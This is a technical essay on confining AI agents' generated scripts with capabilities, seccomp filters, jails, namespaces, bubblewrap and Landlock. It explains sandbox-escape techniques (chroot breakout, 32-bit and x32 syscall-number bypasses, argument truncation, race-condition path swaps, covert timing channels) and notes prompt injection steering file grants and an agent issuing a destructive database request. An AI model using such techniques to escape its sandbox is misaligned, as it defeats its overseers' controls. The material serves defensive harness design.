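Keeping the script away from the private key does not protect the sales figures, because the script has to read them. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Here the caller is the harness, so the script may return a total to it but must not send the figures anywhere else.

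For decades many security researchers believed that capability systems could not enforce confinement. Their main evidence was an argument W. E. Boebert published in 1984, which Miller and colleagues reconstruct. The argument involves two processes, one with low clearance and one with high, and a memory segment at each level. Information may flow up but not down, so the low process can read and write the low segment, while the high process can read the low segment but not write to it.

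In Boebert's attack, the low process has a capability to write to the low segment and stores it in that segment. The high process reads the capability from there and can then use it to copy secrets into the low segment, where the low process can read them.

The attack works only if a program can store and read a capability as ordinary data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data and require separate permission to transfer each. If the high process may read only data from a lower level, it cannot obtain a working capability that way. The attack succeeds where a capability is a secret string of bits, unless the designers add further protection. Many credentials on a developer's machine are strings of this kind. For example, anyone who learns an access key for an online service can use it, so a script that has the key can pass it on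 by printing it.

Miller and Shapiro also show how to build a confined program. The supplier provides only code, without any capabilities, and the customer starts the program and supplies every capability it will hold. They compare this to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer, where the buyer can see that no wires come out of the box. The arrangement works well for an agent's script, because the harness receives the script as text and starts it. It does not work for an online conversion service, which is already running and may have connections that the customer cannot see.

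In 1997, Wallach and colleagues raised the related objection that two programs that can exchange references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement. This is correct, so a harness that runs two scripts can keep their authority separate only if it gives them no shared object through which references can pass. Miller and Shapiro's example of a safe connection is an object that accepts only integers from one program and lets the other read them.

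Critics also called revocation infeasible in capability systems. Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it. But if the program reaches a file through a forwarder, clearing the forwarder makes the program's capability useless. The program still has permission to call the forwarder but no longer has authority over the file, a change the critics missed because they looked only at permissions.

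Forwarders make auditing harder. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert wanted to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Such a list would include the forwarder but not the programs that reach the object through it, so the officer would have to trace each forwarder and know how it behaves. A harness that needs to report what a script could reach can more easily record each grant when making it than reconstruct the list afterwards.

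### Covert channels

The proofs above apply only to communication that the system is meant to provide. Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude covert channels, which carry information through something not designed for it. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives system load, locks and power consumption as examples. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a classic case in which one process fills a system-wide resource, such as a table, and another checks whether it is full. By repeatedly filling and emptying the resource, the first process can send a series of ones and zeros.

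Least authority limits what a script can leak through a covert channel, even if the channel stays open. Suppose the sales script has no network access, but an attacker controls another program on the same machine that does. The script could signal to that program by alternately keeping the processor busy and leaving it idle. At an assumed rate of 100 bits a second, a ten-second run could send 1,000 bits. Sending the private key's 24,000 bits would take 24 runs, and an agent might make 200 in one session. But a script confined to sales.csv could not read the key, so it could leak only sales data.

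In a 1975 comment on Lampson's problem, which appears in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that a system can block ordinary storage channels with little overhead, but that blocking covert channels brings an "unreasonable performance penalty". To remove timing channels, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity. Lipner was unsure this was possible, since users can also tell the time outside the system. Running the script on its own machine removes most of the problem, because no other program is there to receive the signal.

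### Capsicum: capabilities added to Unix

Few developers can rewrite all their software for a pure capability system. Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, adds capabilities to Unix so that a program can give up its ambient authority partway through execution. Watson, Murdoch and colleagues call it a hybrid capability system in *Towards a Theory of Application Compartmentalisation*.

A program starts normally and opens the files and connections it needs. It can then restrict each descriptor, for example to reading only. This is stricter than opening the file read-only, because on Unix the owner of a file can change its permissions even through a read-only descriptor. Finally, the program calls `cap_enter`, which puts the process into capability mode. From then on, the kernel refuses any system call that finds a resource by a system-wide name, such as a full file path. Neither the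 process nor any process it starts can leave this mode.

The process can still use the descriptors it holds, accept new ones from other processes, and open files inside a folder for which it has a descriptor. In the original design it could not use `..`, the Unix notation for "one folder up". MIT's course notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* explain why, using a race between two threads (parts of one program that run at the same time). In the example, the process has access to the folder `/foo`, and one thread asks for a path that goes down several folders and then up two. While the kernel is following the path, the other thread moves the deepest folder to just below `/foo`. The first step up now leads to `/foo`, and the second leads outside it.

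For the sales script, the harness would open sales.csv and an output pipe, start a child process, restrict both descriptors and enter capability mode before running any generated code. Attempts to open the private key or connect to a server would then fail. Python normally loads libraries by file path when a script first imports them, so the harness would have to load them beforehand or provide a descriptor for the library folder.

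According to the notes from MIT, developers changed two lines of tcpdump, which displays network traffic, for the basic version and eight for a version that also restricted its input and output. The compression program gzip needed 409 changed lines because its developers had to move the compression code into a separate process and pass data back and forth. They also introduced a bug that kept the user's chosen compression level from reaching that process.

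Capsicum's designers also compared how much code it took to sandbox Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, on different operating systems. The Windows version, which used access control lists, took about 22,000 lines. A Linux version built on an early and very strict system-call filter took about 11,000. A Linux version that used a restricted view of the file system and a macOS version that used Apple's sandbox took about 600 each. A version using SELinux, a Linux system for administrator-defined access rules, took 200, and the Capsicum version took about 100.

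These counts measure the work of fitting each mechanism to one program, and the resulting levels of protection differ. For example, the 600-line Linux version did not restrict network access. Chromium also suited Capsicum because its developers had already split it into processes that communicate through descriptors. A program that opens files all over the disk would need far more work.

Developers also have to choose where to divide a program. Watson and colleagues use `fetch`, a small FreeBSD download tool, as an example. They put its code for encrypted connections into a sandbox because such code has a history of vulnerabilities. But if a user downloads files from two sites in one run, an attack from the first site could still tamper with the file from the second. A separate sandbox for each site prevents this but requires more programming and running time. According to MIT, starting a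 new sandboxed process takes about a millisecond, a short time compared with the seconds an agent's commands usually take.

Capsicum's guarantees depend on the whole FreeBSD kernel being free of relevant bugs and on its developers having found every route to a resource that bypasses descriptors. Capsicum also treats each descriptor as a single unit, so it can allow or deny a database connection but cannot allow queries and forbid deletions over that connection. This limitation would have mattered in the PocketOS case, where the agent sent a destructive request over a connection it was allowed to use. A forwarding program that passes on only permitted requests could allow the queries and block the deletions.

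### seL4: a kernel with proofs

Ordinary kernels contain millions of lines of code, and a mistake in any of them may let a program escape confinement. seL4 reduces that risk with a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, leaving file systems, network software and most device drivers to run outside it as ordinary processes. A process needs a capability for everything it uses through the kernel, including memory.

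In 2009 seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. In 2011 they added a proof of integrity, which shows that, given a map of which components hold which capabilities, a component can change only what the map allows and cannot acquire authority beyond it. A proof about information flow followed in 2013. It shows that a component can learn about another only if the map permits information to pass between them.

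The proofs assume that the processor works as documented, that the startup code and the small amount of assembly code are correct, and that devices cannot bypass the kernel to write to memory. The information-flow proof also requires the kernel to divide processor time on a fixed schedule, and drivers to check their devices regularly instead of letting the devices interrupt the processor. It covers information that a component could read from the kernel's state, but not information carried by timing, such as the processor-load signal in the sales example.

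The seL4 proofs cover the kernel but not the programs that run on it. Suppose a file server holds a capability to the whole disk and returns the private key to any script that requests it. The script can then get the key even though the kernel has enforced every capability correctly. It has no permission to read the key from the disk, but it has the authority to obtain it through the server. A harness built on seL4 must therefore deny the script access to such a server or ensure that the server checks the script's requests.

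Most agents are also designed to run on Linux and use its package managers, compilers and shells. A developer can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, but the proofs then cover only the boundary around that machine, and Linux alone separates the scripts inside it.

### Time as something a program must be given

A program whose access to files and connections is limited by capabilities can still loop forever. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denying legitimate users access to their information as a security violation, so a security system also has to deal with runaway programs. Some capability systems do so by requiring that a program be granted processor time before it can run.

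KeyKOS, which Hardy and his colleagues built at Key Logic, limited processor time with meters. A meter was an object that held processor time, and a process could run only if it had a capability to a meter with time left. Meters formed a hierarchy, and a running process used up time from its own meter and every meter above it. When a meter ran out, the process stopped until whoever controlled the meter added more.

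A script therefore cannot gain processor time by starting copies of itself, as it can under per-process limits. If the harness gives it a meter holding 10 seconds of processor time, the script can divide those 10 seconds among itself and its copies but cannot add to them.

Newer versions of seL4 have a similar object, the scheduling context. It contains a budget and a period, for example 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 10. With that budget, a script gets a fifth of one processor core, so a calculation that needs 10 seconds of processor time takes about 50 seconds to finish. A thread without a scheduling context does not run. Only a holder of a separate control capability can set the budget, so the script cannot raise it.

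A program on seL4 can also lend its scheduling context to a server while the server handles its request. The server's work then counts against the caller's budget, whereas Monty's time limits exclude work done in host functions. If the budget runs out partway through a request, the system needs a handler that either supplies more time or makes the server abandon the request cleanly.

With meters or scheduling contexts, a system can grant processor time through a capability, just as it grants access to a file. The harness starts the script with capabilities to read sales.csv, write to the output pipe and use 10 seconds of processor time. The script can use nothing else. The harness still needs a separate limit on elapsed time.

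### When nobody knows what a task will need

The main practical objection to least authority is that nobody can list in advance what a task will require. Capsicum's history supports this objection. MIT's notes describe the usual method as putting a program in a sandbox and seeing what breaks, because programs often open files long after they start. Agents make the problem worse because their steps are not fixed in advance. An agent totalling sales.csv may find that some amounts are in euros and need exchange rates from another file. If the harness grants too little access, the task fails. After several failures, a developer may grant access to everything.

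The harness can address this by starting with very little authority and adding more when needed. Miller and Shapiro mention one pattern for doing so, the powerbox, a trusted component that holds broad authority and hands out small parts of it as the user chooses. When a text editor needs a file, it calls the powerbox, which shows a file-selection window. The user picks a file, and the powerbox gives the editor a capability to that file alone. Web browsers handle uploads in the same way, giving the site only the file the user chose.

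Users would have chosen the file anyway, so the powerbox adds no extra step. With an approval prompt, the user has to judge an action that the program has already chosen, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all such actions. Someone attaching a holiday photo to a message has no reason to select a private key. A prepared prompt can still lead a user to choose the wrong file, but the user would have to find and select it.

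The powerbox pattern suits agents less well than text editors, because people use agents to avoid taking part in every step. If the model makes the selection for the user, an attacker who controls the model through prompt injection also controls the selection. The powerbox would then give the private key to anyone who could make the model request it, and the agent would in effect have ambient authority again.

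A harness can avoid much of this by basing its first grants on what the user has already said or done. A user who asks for the total of a column in sales.csv has named the file, and one who opens an agent in a project folder has indicated the folder. The harness can grant access to these automatically, let the model request more, and show the user only requests that go beyond the folder. A request for the exchange-rate file in the same folder would need no prompt, while a request for the private key would be unusual enough to stand out.

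The first grant can be useful even if it is broader than the task needs. If a harness gives the sales script the entire work folder, a faulty script could still delete everything in it. But the script cannot read the private key, which is outside the folder, and without a network capability it cannot send the sales figures to an outside server.

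## System-call filters: seccomp

Linux has no direct counterpart to Capsicum's capability mode, but its kernel has a feature called seccomp (short for "secure computing") that lets a process give up system calls. A process that can no longer make the call that opens files cannot open the private key, even though its user account has permission to read it.

### Strict mode

The oldest form of seccomp, strict mode, allows a thread only four system calls. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* lists them as `read`, `write`, `_exit` (which ends the thread), and `sigreturn` (which lets a program resume after handling a signal). The kernel kills a thread that makes any other call. Since `read` and `write` work only on descriptors, the thread can keep using files and pipes already open but cannot open others.

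The manual suggests strict mode for number-crunching programs that receive untrusted code through a pipe. Few other programs can run in it, because a thread in strict mode cannot request more memory from the kernel. It also cannot exit in the usual way, since the C library's `exit` function calls `exit_group`, which strict mode forbids. The 11,000-line Linux version of Chromium's sandbox uses this filter.

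A thread in strict mode can still loop forever, and an ordinary alarm may not stop it because the thread can use `sigreturn` to block every signal except SIGKILL and SIGSTOP. The harness therefore needs a timer that sends SIGKILL, or a hard rlimit on processor time.

### Filter mode

In filter mode, a developer writes a small program, and the kernel runs it on every system call the process makes. This filter uses the instructions of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which was originally designed to select network packets. The kernel gives the filter the number of the call, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and the raw values of up to six arguments.

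A filter can compare values and jump only forward, so it cannot loop. Because it is also limited to 4,096 instructions, it always finishes.

A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it cannot enforce Schneider's policy against sending a message after reading a file. A harness can approximate the policy by having trusted code read the file and then install a filter that blocks sending, before any untrusted code runs.

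The filter returns one of eight verdicts. The table lists them from highest to lowest precedence, without the prefix `SECCOMP_RET_` that begins each name.

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process without making the call |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call, which may leave the rest of the process in a corrupt state |
| `TRAP` | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal that the program can handle |
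| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns an error number chosen by the filter |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Pauses the call and passes it to a supervising process |
| `TRACE` | Passes the call to a tracing program such as a debugger, or returns an error if there is none |
| `LOG` | Records the call and makes it |
| `ALLOW` | Makes the call |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on each system call and takes the action with the highest precedence. A new filter can therefore block more calls but cannot allow one that an existing filter blocks.

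### A filter for the sales script

Suppose the harness has opened sales.csv as descriptor 3 and connected the output pipe as descriptor 1. It starts Python, loads the libraries the script may need, closes all other descriptors and installs a filter with these rules:

```
1. If the architecture is not x86-64, kill the process.
2. If the call number is 0 (read), allow the call.
3. If the call number is 1 (write), allow the call.
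4. If the call number is 9, 11 or 12 (memory), allow the call.
5. If the call number is 231 (exit_group), allow the call.
6. Otherwise, return the error "operation not permitted".
```

The numbers are for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors (x86-64 in Linux). Python also makes a few other calls, such as one to find a file's size, so a working list would be somewhat longer.

When the script prints its 12-character total, Python makes system call number 1. The arguments are 1 (the descriptor), the memory address of the text, and 12 (its length). The architecture is correct and the call number is not 0, so the filter reaches rule 3, which allows the call. The kernel then writes the total to the pipe.

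A doctored script might next try to open the private key. Python makes call number 257, `openat`, which matches none of the first five rules. The kernel applies rule 6 and returns an error without looking for the file, and Python raises an exception. The script can catch the exception and try to contact a server instead, but connecting starts with call number 41, `socket`, which the kernel also refuses under rule 6.

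The harness could tighten the filter further by checking arguments. If rule 3 allowed `write` only when the first argument was 1, the script could not use that call to change sales.csv. But if the harness had opened the file for both reading and writing, the script could still use call number 9 to map it into memory and change it there. The harness should therefore open sales.csv for reading only.

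Rule 1 is necessary because call numbers differ between architectures, and an x86-64 machine can also run calls made in the older 32-bit convention. In that convention, number 11 is `execve`, which starts another program. Without rule 1, a script could make 32-bit call number 11, and the filter would allow it because the same number is a harmless memory call in the 64-bit convention. The kernel documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, describes forgetting this check as the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

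### Why hostile code cannot shake off a filter

A forked child process inherits its parent's filters, which stay in force when `execve` loads a new program. A process can add filters but not remove them. If a script starts a shell that starts a compiler, all three run under the same restrictions.

A process without administrator rights must set the `no_new_privs` flag before it can install a filter. Linux normally lets certain programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's rights instead of those of the user who starts them. Once the flag is set, starting such a program no longer gives the process extra rights.

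The flag also protects those programs from malicious filters. Suppose an attacker installed a filter that made `setuid`, the call a program uses to give up administrator rights, report success without doing anything. If the attacker then started a privileged program, it would still have its administrator rights after trying to drop them, and the attacker might be able to exploit that.

By default, a seccomp filter covers only the thread that installs it and any threads or processes that thread starts later. If Python already has other threads running, they stay unfiltered unless the harness sets an option that applies the filter to all of them. Before Linux 4.8, a sandboxed process that could trace another could also make a forbidden call despite the filter, because the kernel did not check a call again after a tracing program had changed it.

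The program that installs the filter is part of the trusted computing base. In June 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in its container software that let a crafted build request turn off seccomp for the container running the build.

### File names and the gap between check and use

The sales filter blocks every attempt to open a file because it cannot allow sales.csv while blocking the private key. To open a file, a program stores the file's name in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer, which is the name's address. The filter receives the address but cannot read the name stored there.

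The restriction is deliberate, because the program could otherwise change the name after the filter had approved it and before the kernel used it. The kernel's documentation presents this protection as an advantage of BPF over earlier tools that intercepted system calls. It also warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other mechanisms.

Garfinkel (2003) describes these problems in *Traps and Pitfalls*, drawing on his work building Janus, one of the earlier tools. Janus paused a program at each sensitive call and had a separate process decide whether to allow it. Suppose the policy permits reading only `/tmp/foo`. One process asks to open that file, and Janus reads the name and approves the call. Before the kernel reads the name, a second process that shares the same memory changes it to `/etc/shadow`, which holds users' scrambled passwords, and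 the kernel opens that file instead.

The attack needs shared memory, which any program with two threads has. It does not work on plain numbers such as descriptors, because the kernel copies those as soon as the call begins. Garfinkel prevented it by copying names into kernel memory before Janus checked them. The code for this made up about a quarter of Janus's kernel module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines.

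Fixing the name does not fix which file it refers to. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path, and a program can change a link between the check and the use. Garfinkel tried three successive rules against this and found a hole in each:

- Janus refused to let programs create links to files they could not freely access. But a program could rename a dangerous link that already existed.
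- Janus refused to let programs create or rename links at all. But a program could rename a folder and put another in its place that contained a dangerous link.
- Janus refused to open a file if its name was a link. But the check covered only the last part of the path, and any folder earlier in the path could also be a link.

He concluded that blocking selected calls and arguments could not solve the problem in general.

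Garfinkel's team also made the mistake of keeping their own record of what each descriptor was. A program could make the record wrong with `dup2`, which copies one descriptor over another, and then get permission for a network operation the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error for years. The simplest remedy was to get this information from the kernel.

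A seccomp policy has to account for the ways a process can access or create files without using the file-opening calls. A process can receive an open descriptor from another process, or ask a background service to look something up. A crashing program can also create a file by writing out a copy of its memory.

### Handing a call to a supervisor

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can pass a call from the process it restricts, the target, to another process, the supervisor, which handles it, as *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes. If the sales script tries to open rates.csv to get exchange rates and the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, the kernel pauses the calling thread and sends the supervisor the details of the call. Unlike the filter, a supervisor with the necessary rights can read the file name from the target's memory.

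The supervisor may tell the kernel to carry out the call, but this leaves the same gap that Garfinkel found. While one thread waits for the answer, another can replace `rates.csv` with the path of the private key, and the kernel will open whatever name it finds when the call resumes. The manual therefore forbids using notifications to make security decisions about a call. Letting a call continue is safe only if the kernel or another mechanism would block any dangerous version of it anyway.

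The supervisor can instead carry out the operation itself. It copies the name into its own memory, checks the copy, opens the file and places a duplicate of the descriptor in the script's process (possible since Linux 5.9). The kernel then returns the descriptor's number to the script as if the original call had succeeded. Because the kernel never carries out the script's call, changing the name in the script's memory after the copy has no effect. The supervisor works much like a powerbox, giving the script access to one file at a time.

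A supervisor that opens files can become a confused deputy. If the script can create a link called `rates.csv` that points to the private key, a supervisor that checks only the name will open the key with its own permissions. The supervisor can avoid this by using `openat2`, a newer call that can refuse links anywhere in a path.

The supervisor also has to check that each request is still pending. A signal can interrupt the waiting call, after which the target may reuse the memory that held the file name. The target may also exit, and the kernel may give its ID to an unrelated process. The supervisor should therefore check after opening the target's memory and again after reading the file name, before acting on it. If the supervisor stops running, later calls that need it fail with an error, so a crash does not give the target more access.

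### Allow-lists, deny-lists and Docker's default profile

An allow-list blocks every system call except those it lists, while a deny-list blocks only those it lists. The manual strongly recommends allow-lists. When Linux gains a dangerous call, a deny-list allows it until someone updates the list.

A program can also make a forbidden call under a different number. Some Linux kernels accept an alternative calling convention, x32, that uses the x86-64 architecture code but adds 2³⁰ to each call number. A deny-list that blocks only number 257 would let a program open files with call number 1,073,742,081. An allow-list would block that call because its number is not listed.

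A program can also evade a filter through a system call's arguments. It passes a file descriptor in a 64-bit register, but the kernel uses only the lower 32 bits. If a filter forbids writing to descriptor 3 by comparing the full value, the program can pass 3 + 2³². The filter finds no match, and the kernel writes to descriptor 3.

Docker's default seccomp profile is a long allow-list. Docker says the profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls and describes it as "moderately protective". Most of the disabled calls affect the whole machine, for example by restarting it, setting its clock or loading code into the kernel. The profile also blocks access to the kernel's key store, which containers on a machine share.

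Blocking these calls prevents some attacks. According to Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 6*, exploiting the kernel flaw CVE-2022-0185 required `unshare`, which Docker's filter blocks. But the filter still lets programs open and delete files and connect to the internet. If the container held the private key and had network access, the doctored sales script could steal the key using only permitted calls.

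The sales filter permits only six calls because it is written for one narrow job, whereas Docker's profile has to work for databases, web servers and compilers. A coding agent that installs packages and runs tests needs a list closer to Docker's, and the harness has to protect files and the network by other means.

### Compatibility and speed

A correct filter can stop working when a library changes. Programs usually call functions in the C library, and those functions choose which system calls to make. The GNU C library's `open` function used to make the `open` system call, but since version 2.26 it has made `openat` instead. After that upgrade, an allow-list containing only `open` would break programs that use the function, and a deny-list containing only `open` would no longer block the function.

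Filters can also create faults in rarely used parts of a program, where testing may not find them. Garfinkel found several common background programs on FreeBSD that did not check whether `setuid` had succeeded. If a sandbox refused the call, they would continue with administrator rights. He recommends ending the program if the policy has to forbid `setuid`. The error number a filter returns also matters, because some programs repeated the call forever when they received an unexpected error.

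Developers can find out which calls a program needs by running it with the `LOG` verdict, then turn the logged calls into an allow-list. This works best for a program that does the same things each time. An agent's next script may use a library that none of its earlier scripts used, so a list based on past runs can block a legitimate call.

The kernel runs the filter on every system call, which takes time. The manual gives no measurement and says only that each additional filter adds to the evaluation time. The filter does not slow a script while it computes in its own memory. If a filter took 100 nanoseconds per call, an assumed figure, a script that made 10,000 calls would lose one millisecond. Passing a call to a supervisor takes longer because another process has to wake up and answer, so it suits occasional requests to open a file better than every read and write.

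### One call, many operations

A filter decides whether a process may make a call, but one permitted call can perform many operations that the filter cannot tell apart. `write` can add a line to a file or send a command to a database, depending on the descriptor. The filter cannot read the bytes being sent, because they are in memory it has no access to. So, like Capsicum, it cannot allow queries and forbid deletions over the same database connection.

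With io_uring, a program can queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel, then submit them with one call. The filter checks that call but not the queued operations. Docker's profile blocks io_uring entirely, though Docker says this is because attackers have used flaws in it to break out of containers.

Docker (2026) had less success filtering `socketcall`, an older call that also takes its arguments through a pointer. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a kernel flaw that a program could exploit if it could create a particular type of socket (an endpoint for communication). The `socket` call takes the type as a plain number in its first argument, so Docker added a rule to refuse that type. But programs can also create sockets through `socketcall`, which covers many network operations, and the filter could not read the requested type through the pointer.

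Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` completely in version 29.4.2, assuming that only old programs still used it. The change cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including all Go programs compiled for 32-bit Intel processors. Users could allow the call again in the affected containers, but an attacker inside one of them could then use it to create the dangerous type of socket. Blocking the call only in 32-bit containers would not have been enough, because a 64-bit program can switch to the 32-bit convention and make the same call.

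Docker's developers had met the problem before, when a block on obsolete socket types failed because of `socketcall`, as Cormack explained in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*. He advised users who wanted such a block to forbid all 32-bit calls.

In version 29.4.3 Docker allowed `socketcall` again and moved the rule to SELinux and a similar system, AppArmor. They check the request when the kernel creates the socket, so the rule applies whichever system call the program used. In September Docker used the same method to block another type of socket, which containers could use to communicate with virtual machines on the host. The protection depends on the host's configuration. On a machine that runs neither AppArmor nor SELinux, `socketcall` still bypasses Docker's filter.

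## Jails, namespaces and Landlock

A seccomp filter cannot distinguish sales.csv from the private key, but the kernel can change which names exist for the process, so that no path leads to the key. It can also resolve a path and check the resulting file against rules attached to the process.

### chroot

Every Unix process has a root directory, the folder where the kernel starts looking up paths that begin with `/`. The `chroot` system call, which dates from 1979, changes that folder. Suppose the harness copies sales.csv and the files Python needs into `/srv/sales` and makes that folder the script's root. When the script tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the kernel looks for `/srv/sales/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which does not exist. The script cannot use `..` to leave the folder either, because the kernel does not follow `..` above the root directory.

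Changing the root directory affects only how the script's file paths resolve. The script can still connect to any server, and it keeps the user's ID, so it can kill the harness. It can also use any open descriptor for a folder outside the new root, so the harness has to close those descriptors before it starts the script.

A process with administrator rights can leave a chroot, because the call does not move the process's current folder:

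1. The process creates a folder `x` inside its root, `/srv/sales`.
2. It calls `chroot` on `x`. Its root is now `/srv/sales/x`, but its current folder is still `/srv/sales`, outside the new root.
3. It moves up with `..` repeatedly. The kernel would stop it at `/srv/sales/x`, but the process is not inside that folder, so it reaches the machine's real root directory.
4. It calls `chroot` on the folder it has reached.

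A process with administrator rights can also escape `chroot` in other ways, such as by creating a device file for the disk and reading its raw contents. But Unix normally reserves `chroot` for administrators, because an ordinary user could otherwise build a root directory with a fake password file and start a privileged program inside it. A harness that relies on `chroot` therefore has to start with administrator rights, call `chroot`, and give up those rights before it runs the script.

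Linux 7.3, released in October 2026, adds `fchroot`, which changes the root directory through a file descriptor, and FailFS, a small file system that deliberately fails file operations, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*. Root.cz's *Linuxové jádro 7.3 zlepšuje správu VRAM a zrychluje Btrfs* explains that a process can combine the two to give up absolute paths and reach files only through descriptors opened beforehand. For files, this comes close to Capsicum's capability mode, but it does not restrict network connections.

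### FreeBSD jails

Poul-Henning Kamp and Robert Watson described FreeBSD's jails in 2000. They wanted to confine even a process with administrator rights, so that a hosting company could give each customer full control of what looked like a separate machine. A jail starts with a `chroot` and closes the routes that `chroot` leaves open.

A process in a jail can see and signal only processes in the same jail, and it can use only the network addresses assigned to the jail. An administrator inside the jail can change the ownership of the jail's files and manage its users. In the original design, that administrator could not mount file systems, create device files, load code into the kernel or change the machine's network settings. Processes in the jail, and any processes they start, cannot leave it.

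If the harness ran the sales script in a jail, the script could not kill the harness or find the private key. If the jail had a network address, the script could still send the sales figures to any server that the machine's firewall allowed. The folder that holds the jail also needs to be closed to ordinary users of the host, because an administrator inside the jail can create a program that runs with its owner's rights. A host user who could reach and start that program would run it with administrator rights on the host.

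Jails are an administrator's tool, but a coding agent usually runs under a developer's own account. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025), a programmer's blog post, uses a definition of sandboxing that suits such an agent better. The definition, from a 2009 talk by Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans, is the ability to restrict a process's privileges from within a program, at the program's discretion and without administrative authority over the machine.

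### Linux namespaces

Linux divides the functions of a jail among separate mechanisms. Each type of namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one system-wide resource, and a program can combine the types it needs.

| Namespace | What the processes inside get | What this means for the sales script |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | Their own arrangement of files and folders | The harness can leave the private key out |
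| PID | Their own numbering of processes | The script cannot see or signal the harness |
| Network | Their own interfaces, addresses and ports | The script has no connection until somebody adds one |
| User | Their own mapping of user and group IDs | The script can be administrator inside and an ordinary user outside |
| IPC | Their own shared-memory segments and message queues | The script cannot use these to exchange data with programs outside |
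| UTS | Their own host name | The script cannot rename the machine |
| Cgroup | Their own view of the control-group tree | The script sees less of the host, but its resource limits stay the same |
| Time | Their own offsets for clocks that count from start-up | Very little changes |

The harness hides files mainly with a mount namespace. It builds a new folder tree and adds only what the script needs, using bind mounts, which make an existing file or folder appear at a second place. It then makes the new tree the root and detaches the old one. After that the key has no path, whereas after a `chroot` the old tree is still in place above the new root. A new mount namespace normally starts as a copy of the old one, so the harness has to remove things from it. LWN reports that newer kernels can also create one containing only a single empty file system, to which the harness only has to add things.

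A PID namespace also lets the harness stop a timed-out script and all its descendants by killing one process, the first in the namespace. When that process dies, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, including any that left the script's process group.

Programs on one machine often communicate through UNIX sockets, and a network namespace does not block access to the many that have a path in the file system. For example, ssh-agent, a program that keeps login keys in memory and signs login requests with them, uses such a socket. If the harness leaves that socket in the script's folder tree, the script can use ssh-agent to sign requests without reading the key.

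Creating most types of namespace requires administrator rights. However, as Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, any process may create a user namespace, and it then holds every Linux capability within it. The process can use those capabilities to create the other types. This lets an ordinary developer build a sandbox, but it also lets untrusted code reach parts of the kernel that were once open only to administrators. Some distributions restrict user namespaces for that reason.

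Salaün also argues that namespaces were never designed for access control, offer no fine-grained restrictions, and are complex in ways that can cause security problems, especially when untrusted processes can manipulate them. Salaün created Landlock, a competing tool for access control, but the kernel flaw that required `unshare` to exploit supports the point about security problems.

### Bubblewrap, Seatbelt, pledge and unveil

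Few developers make these calls themselves. On Linux, many tools use bubblewrap, a small program that sets up the namespaces, builds the folder tree and starts a command inside it. The root directory begins empty, and the command line lists everything that should appear there. For the sales script, the harness could run:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
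  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind sales.csv /work/sales.csv \
  --ro-bind total.py /work/total.py \
  --chdir /work /usr/bin/python3 total.py
```

The script can read only the system's programs and libraries, the sales file and itself. It can't change any of them, and it has no network access. `--clearenv` is needed because namespaces do not remove environment variables, which might hold the key for the model service. Bubblewrap has no policy of its own, so the protection depends entirely on this list. If a developer replaces the two `/work` lines with one that binds the whole home folder, the script can read the private key again.

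macOS has no namespaces. Its sandbox, known as Seatbelt, leaves every file where it is and has the kernel check each operation against a profile. A profile might begin by denying everything and then allow reading below one folder. Child processes inherit the profile, and no process can remove it. Apple has marked `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies a profile, as deprecated and has not published full documentation for the profile language. Tools that depend on it could break with a future version of macOS.

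OpenBSD has two simple calls for confining programs. With `pledge`, a program promises to use only certain groups of system calls, such as `stdio` for work on open descriptors, `rpath` for reading files and `inet` for the internet. If the program breaks a promise, the kernel normally kills it. With `unveil`, the program names the paths it needs and hides the rest of the file system. A program can later drop promises but cannot add any. OpenBSD's developers built `pledge` mainly for programs that restrict themselves, and by default the promises lapse when a process loads a new program. A harness that starts untrusted programs therefore has to set a second list of promises that applies to the new program.

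### Landlock: rules a process puts on itself

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, also lets a process restrict itself, but its rules always stay in force when the process loads a new program. Landlock needs neither administrator rights nor namespaces. A harness confines the sales script in three steps after creating the child process and before running any generated code.

A program using Landlock first creates a ruleset and declares which kinds of action the ruleset handles, such as reading, writing and deleting files or connecting to TCP ports. The kernel denies every handled action that no rule allows, and Landlock does not restrict any other actions. Salaün chose this design so that kernel updates that add new kinds of restriction would not break existing programs.

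Next the harness adds rules. For each rule, it opens a folder or file and passes the kernel the descriptor and the actions to allow there and in everything below. The sales harness would allow reading files and running programs under `/usr`, and reading sales.csv.

Finally, the process sets `no_new_privs`, which seccomp also requires, and applies the ruleset to itself. The restrictions then cover the process and all its descendants. A process can apply more rulesets but cannot remove any.

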